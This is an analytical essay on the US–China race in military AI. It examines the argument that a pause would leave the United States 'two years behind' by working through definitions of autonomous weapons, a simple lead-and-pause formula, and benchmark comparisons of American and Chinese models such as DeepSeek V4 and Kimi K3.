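# The US–China race in AI weapons and the "two years behind" argument

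## What counts as an AI weapon, and what being "behind" means

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, from drones that fly themselves to software that sorts satellite images for the officers who choose targets. Those who want this work to go faster often argue that a country that slows down will fall a year or two behind its rival, and could lose a war because of a lag that long. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote his remark in *The AI Race Isn't Real* in order to dispute it.

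Anyone who says a country is "two years behind" in AI weapons needs to specify what it is behind in, because people use "AI weapon" for at least four quite different things.

### Four kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, after someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Pentagon uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

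Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether it or a person picks the target. A missile that steers itself onto a ship chosen by an officer is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts certain "fire and forget" missiles in that class. A supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. The line between the two classes can blur, because the Pentagon's directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that this could in theory cover a drone whose computer vision picks out a particular formation by itself. Governments have not agreed on an international definition. American policy allows autonomous weapons,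 though news reports sometimes claim it bans them. It requires designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials must approve most autonomous systems before development and again before fielding.

American warships have carried autonomous weapons for decades. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that drafted the department's first policy on such weapons, said in a 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that Navy air and missile defenses have an automatic mode because people cannot react to incoming missiles in time. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects the missiles and shoots them down.

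A Chinese example is harder to give with confidence, because a machine that drives or flies itself does not necessarily select its own targets. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that, according to The Japan Times, can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometers an hour. At a parade in Beijing that September, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), displayed uncrewed jets alongside crewed fighters. The American firm Anduril also makes an autonomous aircraft, the Fury. Drone swarms with autonomous target recognition come closer to selecting their own targets. The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* lists them among the projects that Reuters found in Chinese patents, papers and procurement records. But these are still projects, and being able to recognize a target does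 not mean a drone can attack it without a human order.

Decision support is AI that helps people find targets, plan or command but doesn't fire weapons itself. The best-known American case is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It gives commanders a digital map, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, planning tools and computer-vision detections among its functions. Every US combatant command already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with supporting strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. Maven falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it doesn't fire, but at that pace it greatly affects who gets hit.

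In China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University built a planning tool on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the tool assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which the researchers said would take human planners 48 hours. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024, and studied the ones for command, sensing and targeting. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. The requests show what the PLA wants, but they don't show whether any supplier delivered a working product.

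AI for cyber operations attacks or defends computer networks. The PLA's requests include a platform to hunt intruders, lure them with decoys and trace them to their origin. Public evidence for the United States is thin. The U.S. Army's *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead* describes machine learning that flags unusual behavior on a network's computers, but this is a technique, not a named program. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare because it has none of the logistics that slow armies down. Directive 3000.09 exempts AI for cyber operations.

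Militaries also use general-purpose models, which nobody designed as weapons. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given date. The Pentagon ran Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, on its secure servers until the two fell out in early 2026, and it has used a version of xAI's Grok inside Maven. The PLA has asked for DeepSeek by name in several procurement documents. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The P60 also runs on DeepSeek, so the four kinds overlap. A better general-purpose model may improve a planning tool within weeks, but it does nothing for a missile already in a ship's launcher.

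### Five ways to be behind

In this debate, a lead or lag is the number of months or years between one country reaching a capability and the other reaching it. Anyone who cites a figure has to name the capability, because a country can lead in one area and lag in another. The capability may be in research, frontier models, chips, weapons in service, or the skill to use those weapons.

Measures of AI research disagree about which country is ahead. In 2016, China overtook the United States in the number of AI papers among the most-cited five percent. But CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers. The paper warns that with so many statistics available, "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants", but judges from the mixed data that the United States leads overall.

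Lags in frontier models can be short. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a rival, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this example to argue that knowledge about AI leaks to competitors, who learned from o1's release that the approach worked and where to put their effort. A follower can also copy part of the leader's progress through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This one case does not establish how large the gap is today, which has to be measured.

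The United States is plainly ahead in chips, and China's lag there may be far longer than its lag in models. Arbel and Tokson themselves name extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, as a field where leads have lasted for decades, because a rival needs factories, huge capital and know-how that engineers never write down. Chinese military institutions still rely partly on American hardware. The Decoder reports 35 patent filings that refer to Nvidia's A100, a chip under US export restrictions.

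China may be ahead in some weapons already in service, even though the US is usually described as leading in models and chips. OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction* excerpts an article in which three US defense and intelligence officials said that, after the September 2025 parade, Pentagon officials concluded that the American program for uncrewed combat drones was lagging China's. That conclusion covers only one class of aircraft, and the Pentagon officials' budgets may grow if others share it.

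The skill to use the equipment is the hardest part to measure and perhaps the most important. Adoption means turning a technology into equipment, training and tactics that forces use. In the Rodriguez interview, Scharre said that in most tactical revolutions, working out how to use a tank or an airplane mattered more than having it first or even having the best version. Both sides have trouble with this. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA wants decision support partly to make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. On the American side, Scharre recalled that the cavalry had little enthusiasm for tanks.

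### Is it an arms race?

Politicians in both American parties commonly describe AI development as a race between nations that one side wins by being first. Scholars are less comfortable with this framing. Scharre set out the main objection in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Countries may be racing to adopt it across their economies, but that is not an arms race as scholars of war define it.

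Scharre took his definition of an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that it involves abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, driven by the rivalry itself. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and as high as 25 percent. For comparison, Scharre cited an estimate that AI-related research and development made up $5 billion of the Pentagon's 2020 budget of over $700 billion, or about 0.7 percent. By late 2025 he put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

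These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wallace's test concerns growth, and a share of the budget is not a growth rate. If AI's share rose from 0.7 to 1 percent of the budget in five years, AI spending grew about 7 percent a year faster than the budget as a whole. Had the budget been growing at Wallace's normal pace, AI spending would have risen by about 12 percent a year, which is within the arms-race range for that one budget line. Both percentages are rough, so this is only an illustration, but AI spending can grow quickly and still be a small share of the budget. The share also leaves out the private money that pays for most AI development, from which both militaries benefit.

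Scharre's conclusion has held up for total spending, which is what Wallace meant. *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China* (Karaca, 2026) sets four conditions for an arms race and finds that the two countries meet three: they disagree about the balance of power, their militaries plan against each other, and a new technology is suited to weapons. They don't meet the fourth, a sudden and lasting rise in defense spending on both sides.

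Other sources don't apply the spending test. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) defined arms races as "interactive competitions between rival states" that build up particular weapons or capabilities over time. The present contest easily meets that definition. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* uses the term without qualification and reports comparisons with the dawn of the nuclear age. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

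This disagreement is partly about terminology, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) raises the underlying factual question of whether the two large militaries are responding to each other or modernizing in parallel, as they would have done anyway. If each side buys drones because the other does, restraint by one might slow both. Restraint by one changes little if each buys drones because they work, as the war in Ukraine has persuaded many defense ministries that they do.

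Scharre calls the situation a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978 as one where many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, one country might automate its missile defenses to gain a few seconds. Its rival cannot tell whether the faster system will only ever be used for defense, so it automates too, and the first country now faces a faster opponent than before. This can happen even if neither country wants a war. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, once asked what the United States would do if competitors went "to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", borrowing the term from biologists who study predators and prey, so his view is closer to his opponents' than the title of his article suggests.

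Charles Glaser, another scholar of the security dilemma, has pointed out that a state may be right to arm even when it expects its rival to respond, and that making the rival less secure can strengthen deterrence. Arming does harm when the rival's response leaves both states worse off. AI makes that outcome more likely in one respect. Outsiders struggle to tell its military uses from its civilian ones, a problem Kot (2025) calls low "distinguishability," so they prepare for the worse case. A data center's purpose, for example, is harder to judge than that of a shipyard building destroyers.

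Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that talk of a race creates the dilemma, since each round of investment gives the other side new evidence of hostile intent. That seems too strong as a complete explanation, because the two countries had reasons to distrust each other long before anyone trained a large model. Their other objection to the metaphor applies directly to the "two years behind" argument. Military competition has no finish line at which whoever is behind loses, so a country two years behind today may or may not be behind when a war starts.

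### From 2017 to late 2026

Some of the main steps look like replies to the other side's moves. Others, such as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, began at home.

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a national AI plan, with the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.
- 2018: The Pentagon writes an AI strategy and opens a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.
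- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- January 2023: The Pentagon issues its first major update of directive 3000.09 since 2012.
- November 2023: The US State Department issues a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later.
- November 2024: A commission that advises Congress on China calls for a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.
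- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- September 2025: The PLA parades uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets, which *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes as core components of its future force.
- January 2026: Hegseth announces a strategy for an "AI-first" force, as the Kroc Institute reports, and tells the Pentagon to require that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.
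- February 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
- March 2026: Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg makes Maven an official program with stable funding, in a memo that DefenseScoop (2026) obtained.
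- June 2026: Trump signs a memorandum on AI in national security.
- By October 2026: Trump is proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold.

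## The argument, premise by premise

A slogan like Trump's leaves out the reasoning, and so do many warnings about falling behind. Officials and executives tend to make the case in a sentence or two, at a hearing or in a memo, and listeners fill in the rest. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. The rival will not stop.
2. A delay at home becomes a lag of about the same length.
3. A lag in AI becomes a lag in military power.
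4. A military lag of about two years is ruinous, or permanent.
5. Therefore restraint costs more than the risks of going fast.

The fifth line doesn't follow from the other four, because they describe only the harm restraint would do. Weighing that harm against the risks of speed requires an estimate of those risks too. But the argument can still hold if its premises are uncertain. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. A 41 percent chance of ruin would still justify a lot of haste, so a critic has to do more than show that one premise is doubtful.

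### Two claims about two years

People who worry about a two-year gap may be claiming either that a pause would put us two years behind or that whoever leads by two years wins.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to making the claim about pausing at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He warned that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz quotes this remark in an essay written at Convergence Analysis, along with a line from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that China "is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Neither man gave a number in these remarks, and "two years" is probably best read as shorthand for a lag long enough to do harm.

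In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put numbers on the claim about leading. He argued that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, could be as decisive as the advantage that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. He put that advantage at 20 or 30 years of military technology, so his comparison depends on superintelligence doing decades of weapons research in a couple of years. He did not extend the comparison to ordinary weapons, and wrote that the United States could fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and still keep the military balance.

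Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, described a similar process in a podcast interview. Since better AI helps to build better AI, he said, "if you've fallen behind, it's impossible for you to ever catch up". In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) used the interview to argue against a freeze. Alexandr Wang had already predicted in *The AI War and How to Win It* that the winner of this decade's AI contest would be "economically and militarily dominant for the next 50 years". At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which was developing products for the Pentagon.

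Either claim can be true without the other. A pause might put a country two years behind in something that matters little in war. Or a two-year lead might be decisive, but a six-month pause might set a country back by much less than two years.

The claim about leading can even support slowing down. Aschenbrenner thought developers might need to delay by six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their systems, and he wanted a big lead partly so that the United States could "cash in" some of it for safety. If the rival keeps up its pace, a six-month delay reduces a 24-month lead to 18 months, but it leaves a country that was two months ahead four months behind.

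Supporters of speed also disagree about who is ahead. Wang wrote that China was "currently outpacing the United States" and estimated that in 2020 the PLA spent 1 to 1.5 percent of its budget on AI, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the Pentagon. Trump, in a clip Brookings played on a podcast in June 2026, said "We are leading China by a lot." Both men favor going faster, and if the advice is the same whether the United States is ahead or behind, it can't depend on the size of the gap.

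### The Pentagon and the six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Senator Mike Rounds, the top Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, used the argument against the letter the same day, objecting that China might advance in the meantime, according to Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense*.

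Rounds raised the idea again at a Senate hearing the next month. Shyam Sankar of Palantir told senators that "ceding our nascent advantage here may not be wise", and Josh Lospinoso, who heads the company Shift5, called a pause "impracticable", Fox News reported. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, objected instead that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker, according to Defense Daily.

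On May 24, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, rejected a pause on AI for both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. "I know some have advocated for taking a knee for six months," he told an intelligence conference in St. Louis. "No." He said a pause risked ceding AI supremacy to China or Russia (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

Sherman was refusing more than the letter had asked for. The Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects under way in early 2021, including navigation and targeting for an Army fighting vehicle. The letter concerned the training of a handful of very large models by a few companies, and would not have affected most of those projects. The Pentagon's loss would have been a delay in the next generation of general-purpose models, which it might later want to buy.

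### Would China stop?

The first premise usually concerns one country stopping alone. Matheny was talking about a joint pause, which needs an agreement and a way to verify it. China might keep going if the United States stopped alone, but agree to stop if both did.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes between the two cases. In June 2026 his company suggested that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. Amodei then said that every relevant player, "including geopolitical adversaries", would have to agree to a pause and accept verification. In 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, he said he doubted China would act responsibly in a pause but thought it worth trying.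 In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would still support only a verifiable global freeze that included China.

Palantir's leaders wrote in a manifesto quoted by Fortune (2026) that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about whether to build AI weapons.

They are probably right about weapons and decision support. The PLA's thousands of requests to suppliers and its 2025 parade suggest that it wants these tools for its own reasons. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is much weaker. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Beijing is not aiming for artificial general intelligence and wants instead to put AI to practical use (written testimony, Chan 2026). Mateusz adds that the Communist Party has not stated clearly whether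 it wants AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. An American crash program might persuade China to start one. On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called it "complete BS" that China will win if America slows down.

Aschenbrenner's answer to this is that Beijing will join in once it sees what AI can do, and AI can do far more now than when he wrote. But this is a forecast about China's leaders, and it fits poorly with the rest of the argument. The first premise is most believable for drones and planning software, which China is plainly working on, while the fourth, about ruin, is most believable for superintelligence, where China's intentions are least clear. Anyone who combines the two premises has to show that both hold for the same technology.

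Some advocates of speed hardly need the first premise. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told a Senate forum that the United States should pursue military AI "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries", because of what it could do for American forces. He then said the country must seize its "first-mover advantage", so he was also thinking about rivals to some extent. But if the technology is worth having whatever China does, a Chinese pause would not be a reason for the United States to stop.

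### How much a pause would cost

Simple arithmetic can test the second premise. Suppose one country is *L* months ahead in some capability and halts for *P* months. Meanwhile, its rival advances at a fraction *r* of the leader's normal pace. If *r* is 1, the rival covers in each month what the leader would normally cover in a month. If *r* is 0.5, it covers half as much. On the day the halt ends,

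**new lead = *L* − *rP***

A negative result means that the former leader is now behind.

For frontier models, The Cipher Brief cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by about seven months. With *L* = 7, the formula gives these results:

| Rival's pace (*r*) | After a six-month halt | Halt that ends level | Halt that ends 24 months behind |
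|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months ahead | 14 months | 62 months |
| 1 | 1 month ahead | 7 months | 31 months |
| 1.5 | 2 months behind | 4.7 months | 20.7 months |
| 2 | 5 months behind | 3.5 months | 15.5 months |

If the rival keeps pace, a six-month halt uses up nearly all of the American lead. That is a real loss, and people who value the lead are entitled to object. But the United States would have to halt for more than two and a half years to end up two years behind.

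The second premise is exactly right only for a country that starts level with a rival moving at full pace. A country that is ahead loses its lead before it falls behind, while one already behind ends up further behind than the length of the halt. If the United States were 12 months behind in some class of drone, a 12-month halt in that program would leave it two years behind.

The formula also casts some doubt on Sherman's fear. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, put the model gap at about six months and said that a year or two earlier he would have put it at one or two years. Wang's essay, which still treated GPT-3 as the leading American model, put China at most one year behind in language models. If the lead in 2023 was 12 months, the United States would have lost it during a six-month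 pause only if China had moved at more than twice the normal American pace.

### What changes the rival's pace

Kahl's figures also suggest that *r* can exceed 1. For a gap of one or two years to shrink to six months within a year or two, Chinese labs must have advanced between 1.25 and 2.5 times as fast as American ones. This range is very rough because Kahl was speaking off the cuff, but it is evidence against the assumption that a follower moves slowly.

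This pace would not necessarily last through an American halt, though, because part of it comes from having a leader to follow. Amodei argues that distillation lets China extract capability from American frontier models, as Quartz (2026) reported. But a follower can copy only what the leader has already made, so once China caught up, it would have to develop new capabilities itself.

So it makes sense to assume the rival catches up at one pace and moves ahead at another. Suppose China closed the seven-month gap at 1.5 times the normal American pace and then, with nothing left to copy, continued at half the normal pace. It would catch up in less than five months and need another 48 to get 24 months ahead, so the American halt would have to last nearly 53 months.

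Limited access to chips could slow China further. Kahl estimated that the United States and its companies control about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power, and China about 15 percent. Matheny rejected a verified pause but thought that the United States could "at least delay China's access" to some of what it needs. In December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on advanced model development and data center construction, and for a pause on chip sales to China (Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). In the formula, the chip measure would lower *r* during the pause.

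There are also reasons why *r* might rise. Beijing could see an American halt as an opportunity and respond by spending more money and building more power stations. Aschenbrenner pointed out that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He worried even more about theft. If Chinese spies copied the trained parameters of the best American model, the seven-month lead would disappear immediately.

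But theft would erase the lead whether or not the Americans had paused, and a lab that keeps racing keeps producing new models to steal. The remedy is better security. Theft also can't take China past the stolen model, unless that model could do AI research by itself. In that case, China might move much faster than any lab does today. At *r* = 4, a halt of less than eight months would turn a seven-month lead into a two-year lag. The second premise is most dangerous in this scenario, and the formula can't be used to estimate how likely the scenario is.

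The formula also doesn't cover what happens after the halt. The United States would then be the follower and could copy China, which would be easy if Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models. Brose would reply that self-improving AI leaves followers no chance, but that doesn't quite follow. If both countries climb the same accelerating curve six months apart, the difference in their capability on any given day grows, but the delay stays at six months. To show that the delay is permanent, Brose needs a further reason, such as the leader using its advantage to block the follower before it catches up.

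### Restraint short of a halt

Most rules on AI would not stop work altogether, and their costs behave differently.

A testing requirement adds a fixed delay. Suppose the Pentagon had to test each new model for two months before using it. Its forces would get each model two months later than they otherwise could, but developers could train the next model while the tests ran, so the delay would still be two months after ten years.

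A rule that slows development itself would steadily shrink the American lead, though perhaps more slowly than people expect. If American labs worked at 90 percent of their normal pace while Chinese labs stayed at full pace, the lead would shrink by a tenth of a month each month, or 2.4 months over two years. At that rate, turning a seven-month lead into a two-year lag would take almost 26 years.

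Officials who treat every safeguard as a pause tend to overlook these distinctions. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued Hegseth's AI strategy as a memo to its leaders. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and he lists testing and certification, alongside contracting and hiring, among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. Two months of testing would miss the 30-day target without putting the United States two years behind.

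If both countries pause, *r* is zero and the lead stays the same. Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump in September 2026 to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly argued for talks on the speed of frontier development. But a rival that secretly kept working during a pause would have an *r* above zero. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States could pursue safety talks without trusting China or slowing its own work.

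Some lawmakers cite the race as a reason for safeguards rather than against them. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, members of both parties warned that America could lose its technological edge unless it strengthened safeguards, as IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reported. The warning makes sense if the safeguards include security against theft. "Safeguard" can mean a rule that slows the leader by two months, but it can also mean a security measure that preserves seven months of its lead.

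### From a lag in models to a lost war

The third premise is that a country behind in AI will also be behind in military power, but this depends on how its forces adopt AI. In 2023 testimony covered by TIME, Wang told a House subcommittee that the winner is the country able to "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". Wang was describing speed of adoption, though advocates of speed can quote him in their favor. A country could pause the training of new models while its forces got better at using the ones they had.

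Slow adoption can also cancel a lead. If the United States gets a new model seven months before China but takes a year longer to put it into service, it will field the model five months after China does. Huey-Meei Chang said in a statement to a Senate forum that "China doesn't need to be at the cutting edge to win" and warned that the "rapid follower is following rapidly". The Cipher Brief calls the current American lead in models effectively meaningless for the military, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If that is right, losing the lead would matter less than the race argument implies, at least until the armed forces learn to adopt faster.

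In the fourth premise, "ruinous" and "permanent" are separate claims, since a lag can be ruinous without being permanent. Wang's more practical worry was that China might invade Taiwan within five years and that the United States would then have to fight "with whatever military capability we have at the time". On this view, a temporary lag could be ruinous if war came at the wrong moment, though only if the lag was in something that affected the outcome of the battle. When Wang wrote that America could fall "irrecoverably far behind", he was imagining ten more years on the same course, much longer than a six-month pause.

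### Speed against risk

Hegseth's memo turns the conclusion into policy. He wrote that the Pentagon must treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. According to The Decoder, a later strategy covering warships and Marine units makes the same trade-off. Karp had made the same point more casually in November 2025, when he said that the United States must "absorb a lot of risk" in the AI race, as Axios reports in *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race* (2025).

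Hegseth's memo contains no estimate of the risk from delay or the risk from deploying a flawed system. It doesn't distinguish a two-month delay from a two-year one, or a planning tool that drafts a bad schedule from an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong people. Whether a testing rule is worth having depends on these differences. The rule would be worth having if it raised the chance of losing a war by one percentage point and cut the chance of an equally terrible accident by two, but not if those numbers were reversed.

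Aschenbrenner believes more firmly than almost anyone that a short lead could settle the balance of power, yet he still wanted room to stop for six months because he saw losing control of AI as a danger comparable to losing the race. Hegseth's conclusion depends on loss of control being a smaller danger than that, and he gave no reason to think it is.

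## The gap between American and Chinese AI models

The seven-month lead used in the pause calculation is an average. Epoch AI calculates that the gap between Chinese and American models has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, and that every frontier model in that period was American.

Other estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months. Most of them cover the same few Chinese models, so they differ largely because people choose different tests and convert scores into time in different ways.

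### From test scores to months

The first step is to put every model on one scale of capability, even though different models have taken different tests. Epoch and the US government both borrow a method from school examinations, called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In the government's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

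**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))**

If a model's ability θ equals the difficulty δ, the model has a 50 percent chance of success, and if θ is two units higher than δ, the chance is 88 percent. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

The second step is to find when an American model first had the score that a Chinese model has now. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore scores between an American model released more than eight months before it and one released five months before it. A straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of just under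 seven months.

That answer is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers about nine months of progress. GPT-5's interval is just as wide and skewed in the same direction, which suggests that much of the uncertainty affects both scores alike. The comparison between them is probably more precise than the intervals imply, but a difference of a month or two between estimates is too small to matter.

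In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This gap differs from the one between American and Chinese models, though people often treat them as the same because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models.

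Epoch also gives the open-weight gap as eight points. At 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress, almost double the four months Epoch gets by comparing release dates.

### Level on some tests, far behind on others

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. The figure comes from a leaderboard where visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The operators turn the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

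A percentage difference between such ratings means very little. For models rated around 1,500, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and under the usual chess formula voters would choose the higher-rated model 56 percent of the time. If the operators added 1,000 points to every rating, the difference would shrink to 1.6 percent, but voters would still choose the same model 56 percent of the time. Many everyday requests are also easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes are a poor measure of how the models compare on the hardest work.

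Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The downward trend is informative, but converting 6 percent into months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests are rising.

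The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran its own tests in April and found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's results, next to those of the strongest American model it tested, show where the extra six months came from:

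| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity challenges) | 71% | 32%, estimated from a sample |

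Both models answer nearly all the competition mathematics questions correctly, so that test can't distinguish them. V4 falls far behind on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. The questions in ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench aren't public, so a developer can't easily train a model on them.

On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times V4's. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times out of ten. An 8-month gap can therefore mean a large difference in what models can do.

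CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and that is a reason to check its work. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results and published its method. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly, and its estimate is close to Epoch's.

CAISI's next result was a little better for China. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI (2026) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, even though GLM-5.2 had topped one world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself.

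### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a startup in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had toppled the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

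K3's results depend heavily on the task:

| Measure | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Votes on front-end web code | First, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| Simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |
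| Hardest tier of FrontierMath | About 39%, against close to 90% for some US models |

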